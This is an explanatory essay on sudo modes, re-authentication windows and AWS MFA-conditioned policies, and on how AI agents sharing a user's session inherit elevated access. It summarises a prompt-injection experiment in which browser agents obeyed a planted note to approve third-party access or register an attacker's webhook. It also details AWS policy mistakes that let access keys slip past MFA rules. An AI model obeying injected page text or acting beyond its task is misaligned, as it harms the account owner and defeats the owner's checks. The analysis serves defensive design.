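# Sudo modes, re-authentication windows and MFA-conditioned API policies when AI agents share the session

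## What re-authentication proves and how an agent comes to share a session

Re-authentication means proving one's identity again to a service after signing in. Many services require it before an action that could cause someone to lose their account or data, such as changing a password or adding a login key. People often take several such actions in a row, so services commonly accept one re-authentication for a period afterwards, called the elevation window. GitHub, the code-hosting company, introduced its version in 2013 as "sudo mode", named after the Unix command that lets a person run other commands with administrator rights. Cloud platforms' access policies can similarly check how recently a person passed multi-factor authentication.

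All of these gates rely on the assumption that whoever authenticated also makes the requests that follow. That assumption can fail with AI agents, which may work inside the login of the person who started them. A coding agent, for example, runs commands and edits files for a developer, and a browser agent reads and operates web pages for its user.

### What a cookie proves

A web server handles each request separately, so it uses a session to connect a click at 10:05 with a login at 9:00. When a person signs in, the service generates a random string and sends it to the browser. The browser usually stores the string in a cookie, a small file that a website places there, and attaches it to every later request. The service looks up the string and treats the request as coming from the person who signed in. *Session Management*, part of the identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards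 and Technology (NIST), requires the string to have at least 64 bits from an approved random generator, which makes it impractical to guess.

A cookie proves only possession of a secret. NIST defines a session as running between the service and the software that the person uses, so the person is, strictly, not a party to it. The same rules state that cookies "are not authenticators" and that a session may never count as stronger evidence of identity than the login that opened it.

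Programs that call a service without a browser usually send a token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for giving one application access to an account held with another, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A token can stay valid long after the person has closed the application, so NIST forbids services to treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is present.

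NIST's older commentary, *B.6 Session Management*, describes re-authentication as a way to reconfirm, at a given moment, that the person still controls the session. Its example of a risky moment is when the user goes to lunch. At the higher assurance levels, NIST required a password or a biometric because a security key on its own might still be in the machine its owner had left. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) follows the same reasoning and combines different kinds of evidence: something the person knows, has or is. A password plus a security question does not qualify, since both are things the person knows.

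A successful re-authentication at 10:00 is good evidence that the right person was there at 10:00, but much weaker evidence that they are there at 10:20. An elevation window relies on the assumption that the same person is still using the session a short while later, and the reliability of that assumption depends on who else could be using the session.

### The intruders that designers had in mind

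Three kinds of intruder appear in OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web developers from a non-profit security foundation.

The first has stolen a cookie. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, a Google post by Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), describes how this usually happens. Somebody accidentally downloads malware, which copies cookies from the browser's files or memory and sends them to the attacker's server. The attacker then uses the account without needing the password. Criminals bundle and trade this access, which is worth trading because cookies often have long lifetimes.

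Re-authentication also helps protect a session left open on an unattended computer. In OWASP's example, a user forgets to log out of a public machine, and the next person to sit down could change the account's password if the site did not ask for the current one. An archived OWASP page, *Broken Authentication and Session Management*, calls these "walk by" attacks. The proposal for *Sudo mode* in Redmine, a project-management program, cites both remote session hijacking and hijacking by someone sitting at a computer where a session is open.

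In a forged request, the attacker's web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor has an open session. The browser attaches the cookie as usual, without the attacker ever holding it. Sites mostly defend against this by checking that the request came from their own form. Re-authentication is a second line of defence, because the attacker does not know the visitor's password.

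In all of these cases the intruder has some use of the session but lacks the password or the second factor, so a prompt stops them. This protection is weaker while an elevation window is open. If the elevated state belongs to the session, and the cookie identifies the session, a thief who used the cookie during those minutes would presumably get through. When GitHub introduced sudo mode, it said it wanted to confirm dangerous actions without making people type their passwords constantly. That seems a reasonable compromise against a thief, who would have to use the cookie at the right time by chance. An agent doesn't depend on chance, because its user has set it to work in the same session at the same time.

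### One re-authentication at 10:00, one deletion at 10:20

Suppose a developer signs in to GitHub at 9:00 and asks an agent working in the same browser to tidy up an old project's settings. At 10:00 the developer opens another tab to add an SSH key, which lets a computer send code to the account without a password. GitHub's current documentation page, *Sudo mode*, lists this as a protected action, so the site asks for proof of identity, and the developer types a password or touches a security key. The session is now in sudo mode, which lasts until two hours after the latest sensitive action, and the developer leaves for a meeting.

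At 10:20 the agent, partway through its tidying, asks GitHub to delete the project's webhooks, the addresses GitHub notifies when something happens in the project. Other systems, such as the one that publishes new versions, may depend on them. Deleting webhooks is also a protected action, and at 9:50 GitHub would have prompted for re-authentication. Now the request carries a valid cookie for a session in sudo mode, so GitHub deletes them.

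The right person authenticated, and nobody stole anything. The developer may have wanted the webhooks gone, the agent may have misjudged what "tidy up" covered, or it may have followed instructions that a stranger left on a page it read, which is prompt injection. The service receives the same request in each case. Inherited elevation is an agent's ability to use a window that a person opened, and in the first case it is convenient.

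The usual tools for spotting intruders do not help much when an agent shares the session. OWASP suggests re-authenticating after a change of IP address or the enrolment of a new device, but the agent is on the developer's own machine and network. Checks against forged requests test whether a request came from the site's genuine form, and the agent opens and submits that form. Device-bound sessions tie a session to a private key that cannot be exported from the computer's security hardware. The server issues new short-lived cookies only while the browser can prove that it has the key, so a stolen cookie soon stops working on another machine. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) reports that the feature became generally available in Chrome on Windows in May 2026. It protects well against cookie theft, but it does not stop the agent, which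 is using the browser that has the key.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) reports an experiment on a test site whose server treated everything from the agent's browser as the user's session. A page that the agent had to read contained a short note. In one scenario the user asked only for a summary, and the note led the agent to approve a third party's access to the account. In the other the user asked for pending setup work, and the agent registered a webhook to an address that the note supplied. Without a defence, agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. When the note was harmless, no agent attempted the action in 92 runs. The test site did not ask for re-authentication at the point of approval, so the result does not show whether a sudo prompt would have stopped the agent. It does match the situation at 10:20 fairly well,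 when no prompt appears.

Hossen explains the failure with the confused deputy, an old idea from computer security. In the original example, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file and also let callers choose the output file's name. When a caller named the billing file, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it. The browser agent is in the same position because it uses the session's authority on a target supplied by a page, and nothing checks that the authority was meant for that target.

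I think treating an agent's requests as the user's own works when the task names the action, and works badly otherwise. There is a fair argument for doing so in general, since the agent is a tool carrying out the user's task, and services have never distinguished between a person and a script moving the mouse. But *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that a click on a button is a clear and auditable grant of intent, whereas an instruction in ordinary language leaves the agent to work out what the user meant to authorise. Models differ in how well they do this. In one of Hossen's controls, the task named one account and the page asked for access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in all 5 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in none of 8.

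### Three ways of sharing

How much the agent inherits depends on how it got the login. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, has a group that studies threats from agents, and the group considers sharing credentials with agents the most pressing problem. The Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) reports that users give agents passwords, keys, tokens and session cookies, and compares this to giving another person your password. Members of the group have seen private equity firms run assistants on partners' logins to email and document systems, and insurers use agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The group gives no counts, so these observations don't show how common the practice is. In such cases, the audit log shows the partner or the adjuster, regardless of who acted.

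**The same browser profile.** A profile is the browser's store of cookies and settings for one user. An agent working inside it needs no password, because the browser attaches the cookies for it. Anthropic documents that once the user connects Claude Code, its coding agent, to Chrome, Claude shares the browser's login state and can reach any site where the user is already signed in. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* likewise describes clicking, typing and filling out forms with the user's existing logins. This is the case in the timeline, and the most direct way for an agent to inherit elevation.

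According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude pauses at a login page and asks the user to deal with it, which sensibly keeps the agent away from the password. But if the agent handles a re-authentication prompt the same way, the user proves their identity, hands the browser back, and leaves the agent working in a newly elevated session. The user was interrupted for one action, but the service may allow such actions for two hours.

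Unless something confines it, a coding agent that runs under the developer's own operating-system account can read the files the developer can read and run the command-line tools the developer has signed in to. The OpenID Foundation group notes that local agents inherit local files, browser sessions and company credentials. A website's sudo mode would not normally cover these tools, because it belongs to a browser session and a command-line tool typically presents its own token. The password entered at 10:00 might therefore be irrelevant to a deletion that the agent sends from the terminal, which might succeed because the token allows it. The terminal also has its own elevation window, that of the original Unix sudo. The terminal and browser are not fully separate, because Claude Code can control Chrome from the terminal. Anthropic leaves that connection to the user, so a downloaded project's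 settings file cannot switch it on.

**A copied token or key.** The user pastes a credential into the agent's configuration. The agent shares no browser or terminal with anyone and may run on a different computer. An ordinary bearer token works without an open re-authentication window, so the deletion would succeed at 10:20 or at any other time. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for hardware-held agent credentials, describes what agents carry today as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". The OpenID Foundation group has seen tokens with four-month lifetimes stored for agents' use. A copied cookie carries the session with it, including any elevation, though the copy would soon stop working if the session were device-bound.

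### What is in dispute

People who design these gates have answered the problem in several ways. Some keep the timed window and argue about its length. Cloud platforms let administrators write the age of the last MFA into access policies. Some designers exempt automation, since it has no person to ask, by issuing tokens and keys that work unattended. Others want a fresh human check on each dangerous action, such as a touch on a security key. South and the OpenID Foundation group argue that agents should have their own identities instead of borrowing people's logins. The choice between these depends in part on three disputed facts: whether an elevation that a developer opens in the terminal reaches a coding agent there, whether one that a user opens on a website reaches an agent in the browser, and how carefully people consider a prompt after approving many like it.

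## The case for a timed window: GitHub sudo mode and similar gates

Defenders of the timed window want to stop intruders without making everyone else type a password before each change. GitHub introduced sudo mode for this reason. The company cited adding an email address or a public key as examples of dangerous actions, and promised that users who took many such actions in a row would have to re-authenticate only "every few hours". GitHub modeled the feature on Unix sudo, which also remembers a recent password for a while.

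A timed window can save a lot of typing. GitHub now requires re-authentication to invite people to an organisation, its term for a shared group account. Without a window, a manager who invites ten colleagues one at a time would face ten prompts instead of one. Fewer prompts may also improve security. Someone who has to type a long password thirty times a day may well pick a shorter one or let the browser fill it in, which makes the prompt weaker evidence that the account's owner is present.

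### What GitHub protects

In its general documentation, GitHub gives four examples of protected actions: changing an email address, authorising a third-party application, adding an SSH key, and creating a personal access token or an application. A personal access token is a string that lets a program act as the user who created it. GitHub protects these actions because each could let a new person or system into the account.

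GitHub's longer list of actions goes beyond this reason. It includes deleting the account, creating and editing webhooks, changing who belongs to an organisation or team, and changing whether an organisation enforces two-factor authentication. It also covers rulesets, which restrict what people can do to important branches of code, and client secrets, which applications use to identify themselves. GitHub notes that the list is incomplete.

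Some of the protected actions only display information. GitHub asks users to prove their identity before it shows them their recovery codes, which let them back into an account if they lose their second factor. This is sensible, because a thief who reads the codes can use them later. GitHub also asks for proof of identity before it lets a user view a webhook.

One authentication unlocks all of these actions. A developer who types a password to look at a webhook can then create tokens or loosen a ruleset for the next two hours without another prompt. An agent in the same session can do the same, even if the developer had only the webhook in mind.

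GitHub accepts a password as proof of identity, even from people who have two-factor authentication. They can instead use a passkey (a cryptographic key that replaces the password), a security key, a code from an authenticator app, or GitHub's phone app, where they type in numbers that the website displays. People who sign in through a social login can get a code by email. GitHub does not accept codes sent by text message here, so anyone whose only second factor is SMS has to type the password.

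Some of these methods give stronger evidence than others that a person answered the prompt. Any program that has the password can enter it, while a security key normally needs a touch. But GitHub documents the same two-hour window for all of them.

### How one authentication can last all day

Because each sensitive action restarts the two hours, the limit is an inactivity timeout in which only sensitive actions count as activity.

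Suppose a developer authenticates at 10:00, which opens a window until 12:00. A protected action at 11:50 extends it to 13:50, and further actions at 13:40, 15:30 and 17:20 extend it to 15:40, 17:30 and 19:20. The developer has typed one password, and the four actions have kept the window open for nine hours and twenty minutes.

*n* later actions spaced 110 minutes apart keep the window open for 110*n* + 120 minutes. Twelve such actions would keep it open for 24 hours, and the rule sets no limit on further extensions.

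Few people work at such regular intervals through the night, but an agent could do so by accident. Suppose the developer asks an agent to check every hour whether a project's webhook deliveries are succeeding. GitHub lists viewing these deliveries as a protected action, so under the documented rule, each check would restart the two-hour window. The session would stay elevated all day, even though the agent would change nothing on the site. Even in the earlier example, the agent extends the window from 12:00 to 12:20 by deleting webhooks at 10:20.

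An overall timeout, counted from the last authentication, would end this, but GitHub documents no such cap on sudo mode and no way to leave the mode early. In *How to exit "sudo" mode?*, an undated thread on GitHub's old community forum, a user named sos4nt asked for a way to leave, and a staff member replied that it was not currently possible. After sos4nt objected that lifting the restriction for several hours "just doesn't feel right" and contrasted it with the five-minute default in Unix sudo, the staff member logged the request.

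Signing out should close the sudo window, since the window belongs to the session, but the person then has to sign in again to do ordinary work. NIST recommends that services give people a readily accessible way to log off. The same reasoning seems to apply to sudo mode, which unlocks more than an ordinary session does. A button that ends sudo mode without signing out would be useful to a developer about to hand the browser to an agent.

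### Accounts that never see the prompt

Some companies create and control their employees' GitHub accounts through an identity provider, the service that handles the company's logins. GitHub calls these accounts Enterprise Managed Users. GitHub stores no password or second factor for them, so it has no credential to ask for. According to GitHub's *Sudo mode now applies to the administrator account for an Enterprise Managed* (2023), they can take sensitive actions without a prompt. The exception is the enterprise's administrator account, which has GitHub credentials and which GitHub began prompting in August 2023. GitHub's current documentation makes the same exception for what it now calls the setup user.

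An agent in a managed user's browser could delete the webhooks at 9:50 or 10:20 without inheriting an elevation window, because GitHub would not prompt at either time. Shortening the window would make no difference to these users, even though their employers presumably care about security.

Google had a similar difficulty with Workspace, its office software for organisations. *Stronger protection for sensitive account actions* (2022) describes an identity check that, at the time, supported only people who used Google as their identity provider. It left out users of SAML, a standard that lets an outside identity provider confirm a user's identity. GitHub is now testing Proof of Presence, an option that sends people back to their company's identity provider before a protected action.

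### Other clocks and what they cover

Several other programs have gates like GitHub's. GitLab's *Sign-in restrictions* describes Admin Mode, for administrators of self-hosted GitLab servers. The Redmine proposal, which its developers wrote for the company Planio, cites GitHub as a model. Silverstripe's *Sudo mode* describes the feature in a content management system, and dknauss's *WP Sudo* documents a plugin that adds it to WordPress.

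| Gate | What it covers | How long it lasts | How the clock runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub sudo mode | Account access, tokens, webhooks, membership, rulesets | 2 hours | Restarts at each protected action |
| GitLab Admin Mode | Most administrator tasks on the website | 6 hours | Runs out regardless of activity |
| Redmine sudo mode | Account data, API keys, memberships, settings, project deletion | At least 15 minutes | Restarts at each protected action |
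| Silverstripe sudo mode | Changes to protected records | The site chooses (25 minutes in the example) | Runs out regardless of activity |
| dknauss's WP Sudo | Plugins, themes, users, important settings, updates, exports | The site chooses | Counts down on screen |

The length of each window is a poor guide to how long an agent could use it. An administrator who enters GitLab's Admin Mode at 10:00 loses it at 16:00, because GitLab counts six hours from when the mode began, regardless of activity. In the example above, GitHub's shorter window is still open at 19:00. If someone does one quick task and stops, however, GitHub's window closes at noon, while GitLab's stays open until 16:00 unless the administrator clicks "Leave Admin Mode". Six hours is a long time, and administrators cannot change the limit, but they can check their list of active sessions to see which ones are in Admin Mode.

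Redmine's window has the same flaw as GitHub's on a smaller scale. An agent can keep it open by performing a protected action at least every 15 minutes, which is unlikely in occasional use but quite possible during a long job, such as reorganising the membership of fifty projects.

In Silverstripe, sudo mode ends when it reaches its maximum lifetime or the session expires, even if a page left open in a browser keeps refreshing itself in the background. One would want the same behaviour with an agent present, although the documentation discusses self-refreshing pages rather than agents.

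The gates also differ in the harm they try to prevent. GitHub's original examples protect account access, because intruders usually try to secure a way back in. Redmine adds project deletion, and the WordPress plugin adds exports and software updates. These additions help with agents, because an agent that misreads its task is more likely to delete or overwrite something than to add a login key for itself. A site that protects only account access would therefore let most of these mistakes through without a prompt.

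### Requests that do not come through the page

A prompt on a web page protects an action only if the server also checks that the user has completed it. Silverstripe lets developers add a password prompt to one component of a page. Its documentation explains that the prompt hides the component until the person enters the password, but doesn't protect the data behind it or the server endpoints that receive its requests. Developers have to add a separate check for those. Without it, an agent that sends requests directly, as a coding agent easily can, would bypass the prompt.

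GitLab's Admin Mode deliberately leaves some of these routes open. Git programs on an administrator's computer keep working without extra authentication. Programs that use GitLab's API need a token with the `admin_mode` permission, which the administrator grants once, when creating the token. The six-hour limit does not apply to that permission.

The WordPress plugin is the most thorough. If someone tries a protected action in a browser, the plugin redirects them to a challenge screen and continues the original request after they pass. Background requests from a page and calls to WordPress's REST API get an error message that sudo is required. Some routes have no browser session to elevate, including the WP-CLI command-line tool, scheduled jobs and application passwords (WordPress's equivalent of tokens). The site's owner can set each of these routes to disabled, limited or unrestricted.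 Version 3.0 added presets for these settings, such as "Incident Lockdown" for emergencies and "Headless Friendly" for sites that rely on automated access.

With those settings, an agent could not avoid the gate simply by moving from the browser to the terminal. The plugin has few known users, though. New Local Media's *Sudo* listed 42 GitHub stars for it in April 2026. The plugin shows that a developer can build such a gate, but it provides little evidence of how well one works on a large site.

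### Google's checks

Google protects a wider range of actions than the developer platforms do but publishes less about timing. Its *Verify it’s you when you complete a sensitive action* lists viewing saved passwords, downloading one's data, buying products, transferring a YouTube channel and adding a forwarding address in Gmail, but doesn't give the length of any window that follows verification.

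Google also requires the person to verify with a phone, signed-in device or security key that the account has had for at least seven days, so an intruder or an agent could not register a new device and use it at once. If the person fails the check, Google may block the action for seven days and then allow it without verification. The delay helps if the owner notices the problem during that time.

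For advertising accounts, Google may prompt once in 24 hours, for example when someone invites a new user or makes an unusual change to a budget. If that means one answer covers the rest of the day, this is the longest window described here. It covers spending, where an agent's mistake could be expensive.

According to Google's *Verify it’s you when you complete a sensitive action in Ad Manager*, the check helps Google verify that programs or bots did not create or use the account for abuse such as spamming. An agent doing its user's ordinary work would not fit that description, but the user would see the same check in both cases.

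In its 2022 Workspace announcement, Google also presents a prompt as a check on intent as well as identity. In its example, an attacker tries to change the name on an account, and Google blocks the change until the true owner verifies that it was intentional. Confirming a prompt about one named action can reasonably serve as evidence that the user intended that action, but not that they intended a different one an hour later.

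### What OWASP requires

OWASP, the web-security foundation, publishes the Application Security Verification Standard, a checklist that developers and auditors use to test applications. An earlier rule, reproduced in OWASP's *Defenses Against Session Management Exploits*, required a full, valid login session, re-authentication or a secondary check before any sensitive transaction or account change. A user who had signed in that morning could therefore proceed without a further check.

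The current version is stricter. OWASP's *V7*, the standard's chapter on sessions, requires full re-authentication before a user changes details that could affect how they log in, such as an email address, phone number, MFA settings or recovery information. This is a level 2 requirement, and OWASP recommends level 2 for most business applications that handle sensitive data, according to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*. Level 3, for fields such as finance and healthcare, adds a further check before highly sensitive transactions or operations. OWASP's separate cheat sheet gives shipping a purchase to a new address as an example of a sensitive transaction.

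Neither requirement mentions an elevation window. On a strict reading, someone who re-authenticates at 10:00 and changes an email address at 11:50 must re-authenticate again before the change. On a looser reading, the 10:00 authentication counts because it came before the change. GitHub's sudo mode depends on the looser reading, which OWASP's wording does not rule out.

The same chapter describes a threat similar to a misdirected agent, in which malicious content runs in the victim's browser and acts through the victim's session. Such a script could also use an open elevation window, so the problem of software sharing a session is older than browser agents. However, site owners can try to keep hostile scripts off their pages, whereas the user deliberately started the agent.

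### Thieves and agents

The window works well against someone who steals a cookie. If a person performs one sensitive action a week, the window is open for 2 of 168 hours, so a thief who tries a protected action at a random moment has about a 1.2% chance of avoiding the prompt. A patient thief has better odds, because a cookie that stays valid for a week would still work when the next window opened.

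OWASP's standard deals with much of this by requiring the application to issue a new session token and cancel the old one whenever a user authenticates or re-authenticates. A cookie stolen on Monday would then stop working when its owner answered the prompt on Wednesday. The thief would need malware still running on the owner's computer to copy the new one.

An agent in the same browser keeps its access when the token changes, because the browser stores the new cookie and sends it with the agent's requests too. The 1.2% figure also does not apply to the agent, because the agent often works during the same hours as its user.

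GLPI's *Re-authentication (“sudo mode”)*, the documentation for a program that organisations use to manage their IT equipment, most clearly describes the attacker these gates are meant to stop, who holds the session but lacks the password, the one-time code and the company login. After 10:00 the agent needs none of these, because the user has already supplied them.

A supporter of the window could reply that services should use permissions to control who may do what. The WordPress plugin's documentation is consistent with this view. It lists WordPress's own permissions among the things the plugin does not replace, and describes the plugin as strongest when an attacker has a valid session but no active window. That is a fair limit for one tool, but most services have no other control that separates an agent's requests from its user's when both use the same cookie.

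The prompt still protects against agents when no window is open. In Hossen's experiment, a note on a page led agents to approve a third party's access to an account. GitHub lists authorising a third-party application as a protected action, so an agent that tried this outside a window would trigger a prompt. A user who had asked only for a summary would have good reason to be suspicious of it. If the user had added an SSH key an hour earlier, the window would still be open and no prompt would appear.

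The effects of an agent's actions can also outlast the window. If an agent creates a personal access token at 10:20, the token can keep working after sudo mode ends. Shortening the window from two hours to 15 minutes would make this less likely, but it would not shorten the life of a token the agent had already created.

A user can avoid some of this by giving the agent a separate browser profile with its own sign-in. GitHub and the WordPress plugin both attach the elevated state to one session, so typing a password in the user's own profile should not elevate the agent's session. The agent would still have all the account's ordinary powers, and a user who answered a prompt in the agent's profile would elevate its session.

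## The case for MFA conditions in access policies: AWS

A separate browser profile doesn't restrict requests made outside a browser, which are often the dangerous ones on a cloud platform. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out servers and storage, which customers manage through a website called the console, a command-line tool, or their own programs. If only the console required a second factor, anyone with a working credential could still delete the same servers from a terminal.

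AWS therefore lets customers put the MFA requirement in the access policy, which AWS evaluates on every request. All three routes end in a call to AWS's API, so a rule enforced there covers them all. AWS describes this as an additional layer of security for sensitive calls, such as terminating (permanently shutting down) a server or deleting important files. Each customer decides which calls are sensitive, whereas GitHub has one list for everyone.

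### What a policy can test

An AWS policy is a document made up of statements. Each statement allows or denies certain actions on certain resources and can include a condition. AWS refuses any request that no statement allows, and one matching Deny statement overrides every Allow.

When AWS receives a request, it collects facts about it, such as the time, the sender's network address and the identity behind it. A policy can test these facts, which AWS calls condition keys, and two of them concern MFA. `aws:MultiFactorAuthPresent` shows whether the person used MFA to get the request's credentials. `aws:MultiFactorAuthAge` gives the number of seconds since they did.

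"Present" is a slightly misleading name. The key describes the credentials, so it can be true when the person has already gone home.

### From a one-time code to temporary credentials

An ordinary access key carries no MFA information. It is a long-term credential that a user creates once, stores on a computer and uses without signing in. To provide evidence of MFA, the user has to exchange a one-time code for temporary credentials.

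AWS's *Secure API access with MFA* gives the example of Anaya, an administrator who wants only a few trusted developers, including Sofía, to be able to stop or terminate servers.

1. Anaya registers an MFA device for Sofía, such as an app that keeps generating new codes. She also writes a policy that allows the two actions only if `aws:MultiFactorAuthPresent` is true.
2. Sofía calls GetSessionToken, an operation of AWS's Security Token Service, and includes the device's identifier and its current code.
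3. AWS checks the code. If it is wrong, Sofía gets an "access denied" error, according to AWS's *GetSessionToken*. If it is right, AWS returns a temporary access key, a secret and a session token.
4. Sofía's command-line tool signs its next requests with these credentials. They include the record of her MFA login, so the request meets the condition and AWS stops the server.

Sofía can also call GetSessionToken without an MFA code. The temporary credentials she gets don't show that she used MFA, so Anaya's policy denies requests made with them.

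AssumeRole, the other operation that accepts a code, lets someone temporarily take on a role, which is a set of permissions, often in another account. Anaya uses a role to let Richard, who belongs to a different account, work on a database table called Books. She puts the MFA condition in the role's trust policy, which controls who may take on the role. Richard calls AssumeRole with his device's identifier and code, and AWS gives him temporary credentials with the role's permissions.

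Credentials from GetSessionToken include evidence of MFA, so AWS can check it on each request. With AssumeRole, AWS checks it only once, when Richard assumes the role. Anaya's policy for the Books table has no MFA condition.

### Thirty minutes for the production bucket

Credentials from GetSessionToken last 12 hours by default, and AWS lets a user choose any period from 15 minutes to 36 hours. Anaya's policy checks only whether Sofía used MFA, so a code she enters at 9:00 lets her terminate servers until 21:00. This 12-hour elevation window is six times as long as GitHub's.

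The age key can make the window much shorter. AWS's *Amazon S3*, one of a set of sample policies, lets a storage administrator use any bucket (a container for files) but closes the production bucket to anyone who has not signed in with MFA in the last thirty minutes. In the full policy, AWS first allows the administrator to list, read, write and delete files everywhere. It then denies every action on the production bucket under this condition:

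`"NumericGreaterThanIfExists": {"aws:MultiFactorAuthAge": "1800"}`

If the administrator enters a code at 10:00, a deletion at 10:20 has an MFA age of 1,200 seconds and succeeds. A deletion at 10:31 has an age of 1,860 seconds and fails. Unlike GitHub's window, this is an overall timeout, so deletions before 10:30 don't extend it. Until they expire, the same credentials still work on the other buckets.

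Customers can also apply a longer limit to all actions. *Use and enforce multi factor authentication*, an older guide from the security consultancy NCC Group, advises denying every action if the age key is missing or exceeds 28,800 seconds (eight hours). A customer could apply that rule to the whole account and add the thirty-minute rule for production, a combination that GitHub's single two-hour window does not allow.

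AWS gives the administrator less help than GitHub does, however. When a login is too old, AWS returns an access-denied error, as it does for any unauthorised request, rather than asking for a code. The administrator has to know that new credentials would solve the problem.

### Four ways to write the rule

Small differences in an MFA condition change which credentials it stops. The table compares four common versions. For the Deny statements, it covers cases where another statement allows the action, since a Deny never grants access.

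| Credentials | What AWS records | Allow, `Bool`, present is true | Deny, `Bool`, present is false | Deny, `BoolIfExists`, present is false | Deny, `NumericGreaterThanIfExists`, age above 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term access key | Both keys absent | Fails | **Succeeds** | Fails | Fails |
| GetSessionToken, MFA 10 minutes ago | Present: true; age: 600 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
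| GetSessionToken, MFA 40 minutes ago | Present: true; age: 2,400 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| AssumeRole, with MFA | No MFA information | Fails | Succeeds if the key is absent, fails if it is false | Fails | Fails |

The dangerous cell is in the first row. A "deny if MFA present is false" statement doesn't apply to requests made with a long-term access key, although whoever wrote it probably meant to deny everyone who has not used MFA. These requests have no `aws:MultiFactorAuthPresent` key, as AWS explains in its reference for condition keys, and under the rules in AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, a `Bool` test on a missing key does not match. The requests therefore go through if the user's policies otherwise allow them.

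Adding `IfExists` to the operator makes a missing key count as a match. A Deny statement then also blocks requests that lack the key, so AWS recommends `BoolIfExists` there. The thirty-minute policy uses the numeric equivalent, so it also denies requests made with access keys.

The plain `Bool` version blocks people who sign in to the console with only a password, because the console creates temporary credentials in the background and AWS sets the condition key to false. A customer who tests the policy this way would see it work, but a script or an agent with a copied access key would still get through.

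The plain `Bool` rule can even give different results for the same access key. When a user calls CloudFormation, a service that creates other resources on request, CloudFormation makes further requests for the user with temporary credentials, and AWS marks those requests as lacking MFA. A direct request to terminate a server would therefore succeed, while one made through CloudFormation would fail.

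`IfExists` causes the opposite problem in an Allow statement, because a missing condition key then satisfies the condition. A statement that allows requests when `aws:MultiFactorAuthPresent` is true or missing therefore admits every long-term access key. AWS's visual policy editor writes exactly that condition when a customer selects "MFA required". AWS documents that the setting requires MFA for the console but allows programs in without it, which few people would guess from the label.

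The same mistake can occur in a role's trust policy. The Korean blog post *IAM role MFA 강제하는 Policy의 결함 조치*, by runjivu, describes fixing a policy that was supposed to force MFA with `BoolIfExists`. The policy worked with popular login tools because they usually call GetSessionToken first, and requests made with the resulting credentials include the MFA condition key. When a user called AssumeRole directly with an access key, the request lacked the condition key, and the policy let them in.

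For the MFA keys, `IfExists` belongs in Deny statements, not Allow statements. AWS concedes that the logic of some combinations is complicated. For example, its support page *How do I enforce MFA authentication for IAM users* discusses a policy that works in the console but not on the command line, and recommends adding `IfExists`. But the faulty policy it prints already contains `BoolIfExists`. The faulty and corrected policies have the same condition and differ only in which actions they exempt.

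### Credentials from AssumeRole

AWS's documents disagree about the last row of the table. *Secure API access with MFA* states that AssumeRole credentials carry no MFA information, so a policy can't check individual requests for MFA. But *IAM JSON policy elements* includes a sample request from an assumed role with the key set to true and an MFA age of 2,800 seconds. If the sample were right, AssumeRole credentials would carry MFA information, as GetSessionToken credentials do.

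The sample conflicts with AWS's key reference, though. It shows the request passing a policy that identifies the user by the key `aws:username`, but according to the reference, requests from roles don't include that key. The flat statement is also more credible than the sample because AWS bases practical advice on it. AWS warns that if a bucket's policy requires MFA, AssumeRole credentials won't work there, even if the user supplied a code to get them.

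The flat statement doesn't establish whether the condition key is absent or false in these requests. The key reference lists it as absent for access keys and federated logins, but leaves it unclear for a role that someone assumed with MFA. Only the plain `Bool` Deny depends on the answer, since the other three statements refuse these credentials either way. The uncertainty is one more reason to avoid the plain version.

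A customer who uses roles has to rely on short sessions instead. Role credentials last one hour by default and can last as little as 15 minutes. But short sessions may offer little protection if the user starts from GetSessionToken credentials. Suppose the trust policy only tests whether MFA is present, and Richard enters a code at 9:00 to get credentials for the default 12 hours. A program holding them could assume the role again every hour without another code. If it last did so just before 21:00, it would keep the role's permissions until almost 22:00, nearly 13 hours after Richard entered the code.

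An age condition in the trust policy would prevent this. If AWS allowed the role to be assumed only within 30 minutes of the MFA code, and each role session lasted an hour, the permissions would end at most 90 minutes after the code. AWS's example trust policy checks only that MFA was used.

### Logins that the keys don't cover

According to *Secure API access with MFA*, the MFA condition keys also don't cover the root user (the login with full access that comes with an account) or security keys that use U2F, an older standard. The person has to type a code from a device instead, and an agent could submit that code too.

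Federated users, who sign in through an outside identity provider, can't have an AWS MFA device either. AWS can't determine whether the provider required a second factor, so the two MFA keys are absent from these users' requests even when they signed in with MFA.

The largest gap concerns IAM Identity Center, AWS's service for signing in to many accounts from one place. AWS recommends temporary credentials for people and suggests Identity Center as a way to get them. But in an undated answer on AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, Ricardo Makino says that Identity Center gives people access through a role and, as far as he knows, cannot pass MFA status to that role. He advises requiring MFA when people sign in to Identity Center and treating their access as evidence that they completed it.

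That is a reasonable check on who signed in, but it no longer tests whether MFA was recent. Under the rules in the table, the thirty-minute policy would refuse every Identity Center user, even one who had passed MFA ten seconds earlier. To pass, the administrator needs credentials from GetSessionToken, which only the root user and IAM users (logins that belong to a single AWS account) can call. An IAM user who calls it from the command line normally signs the call with a long-term access key. So customers can use the age test only by going against AWS's advice on how people should sign in and keeping the kind of credential AWS would like people to stop using.

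As a partial workaround, AWS suggests that the identity provider attach a session tag, a label that records how the user signed in. An example from Okta (2022), a login provider, passes the use of MFA to AWS in such a tag, which a policy can then test through the key `aws:PrincipalTag`. The customer has to trust the provider to set the tag correctly, but it already trusts the provider to identify its staff.

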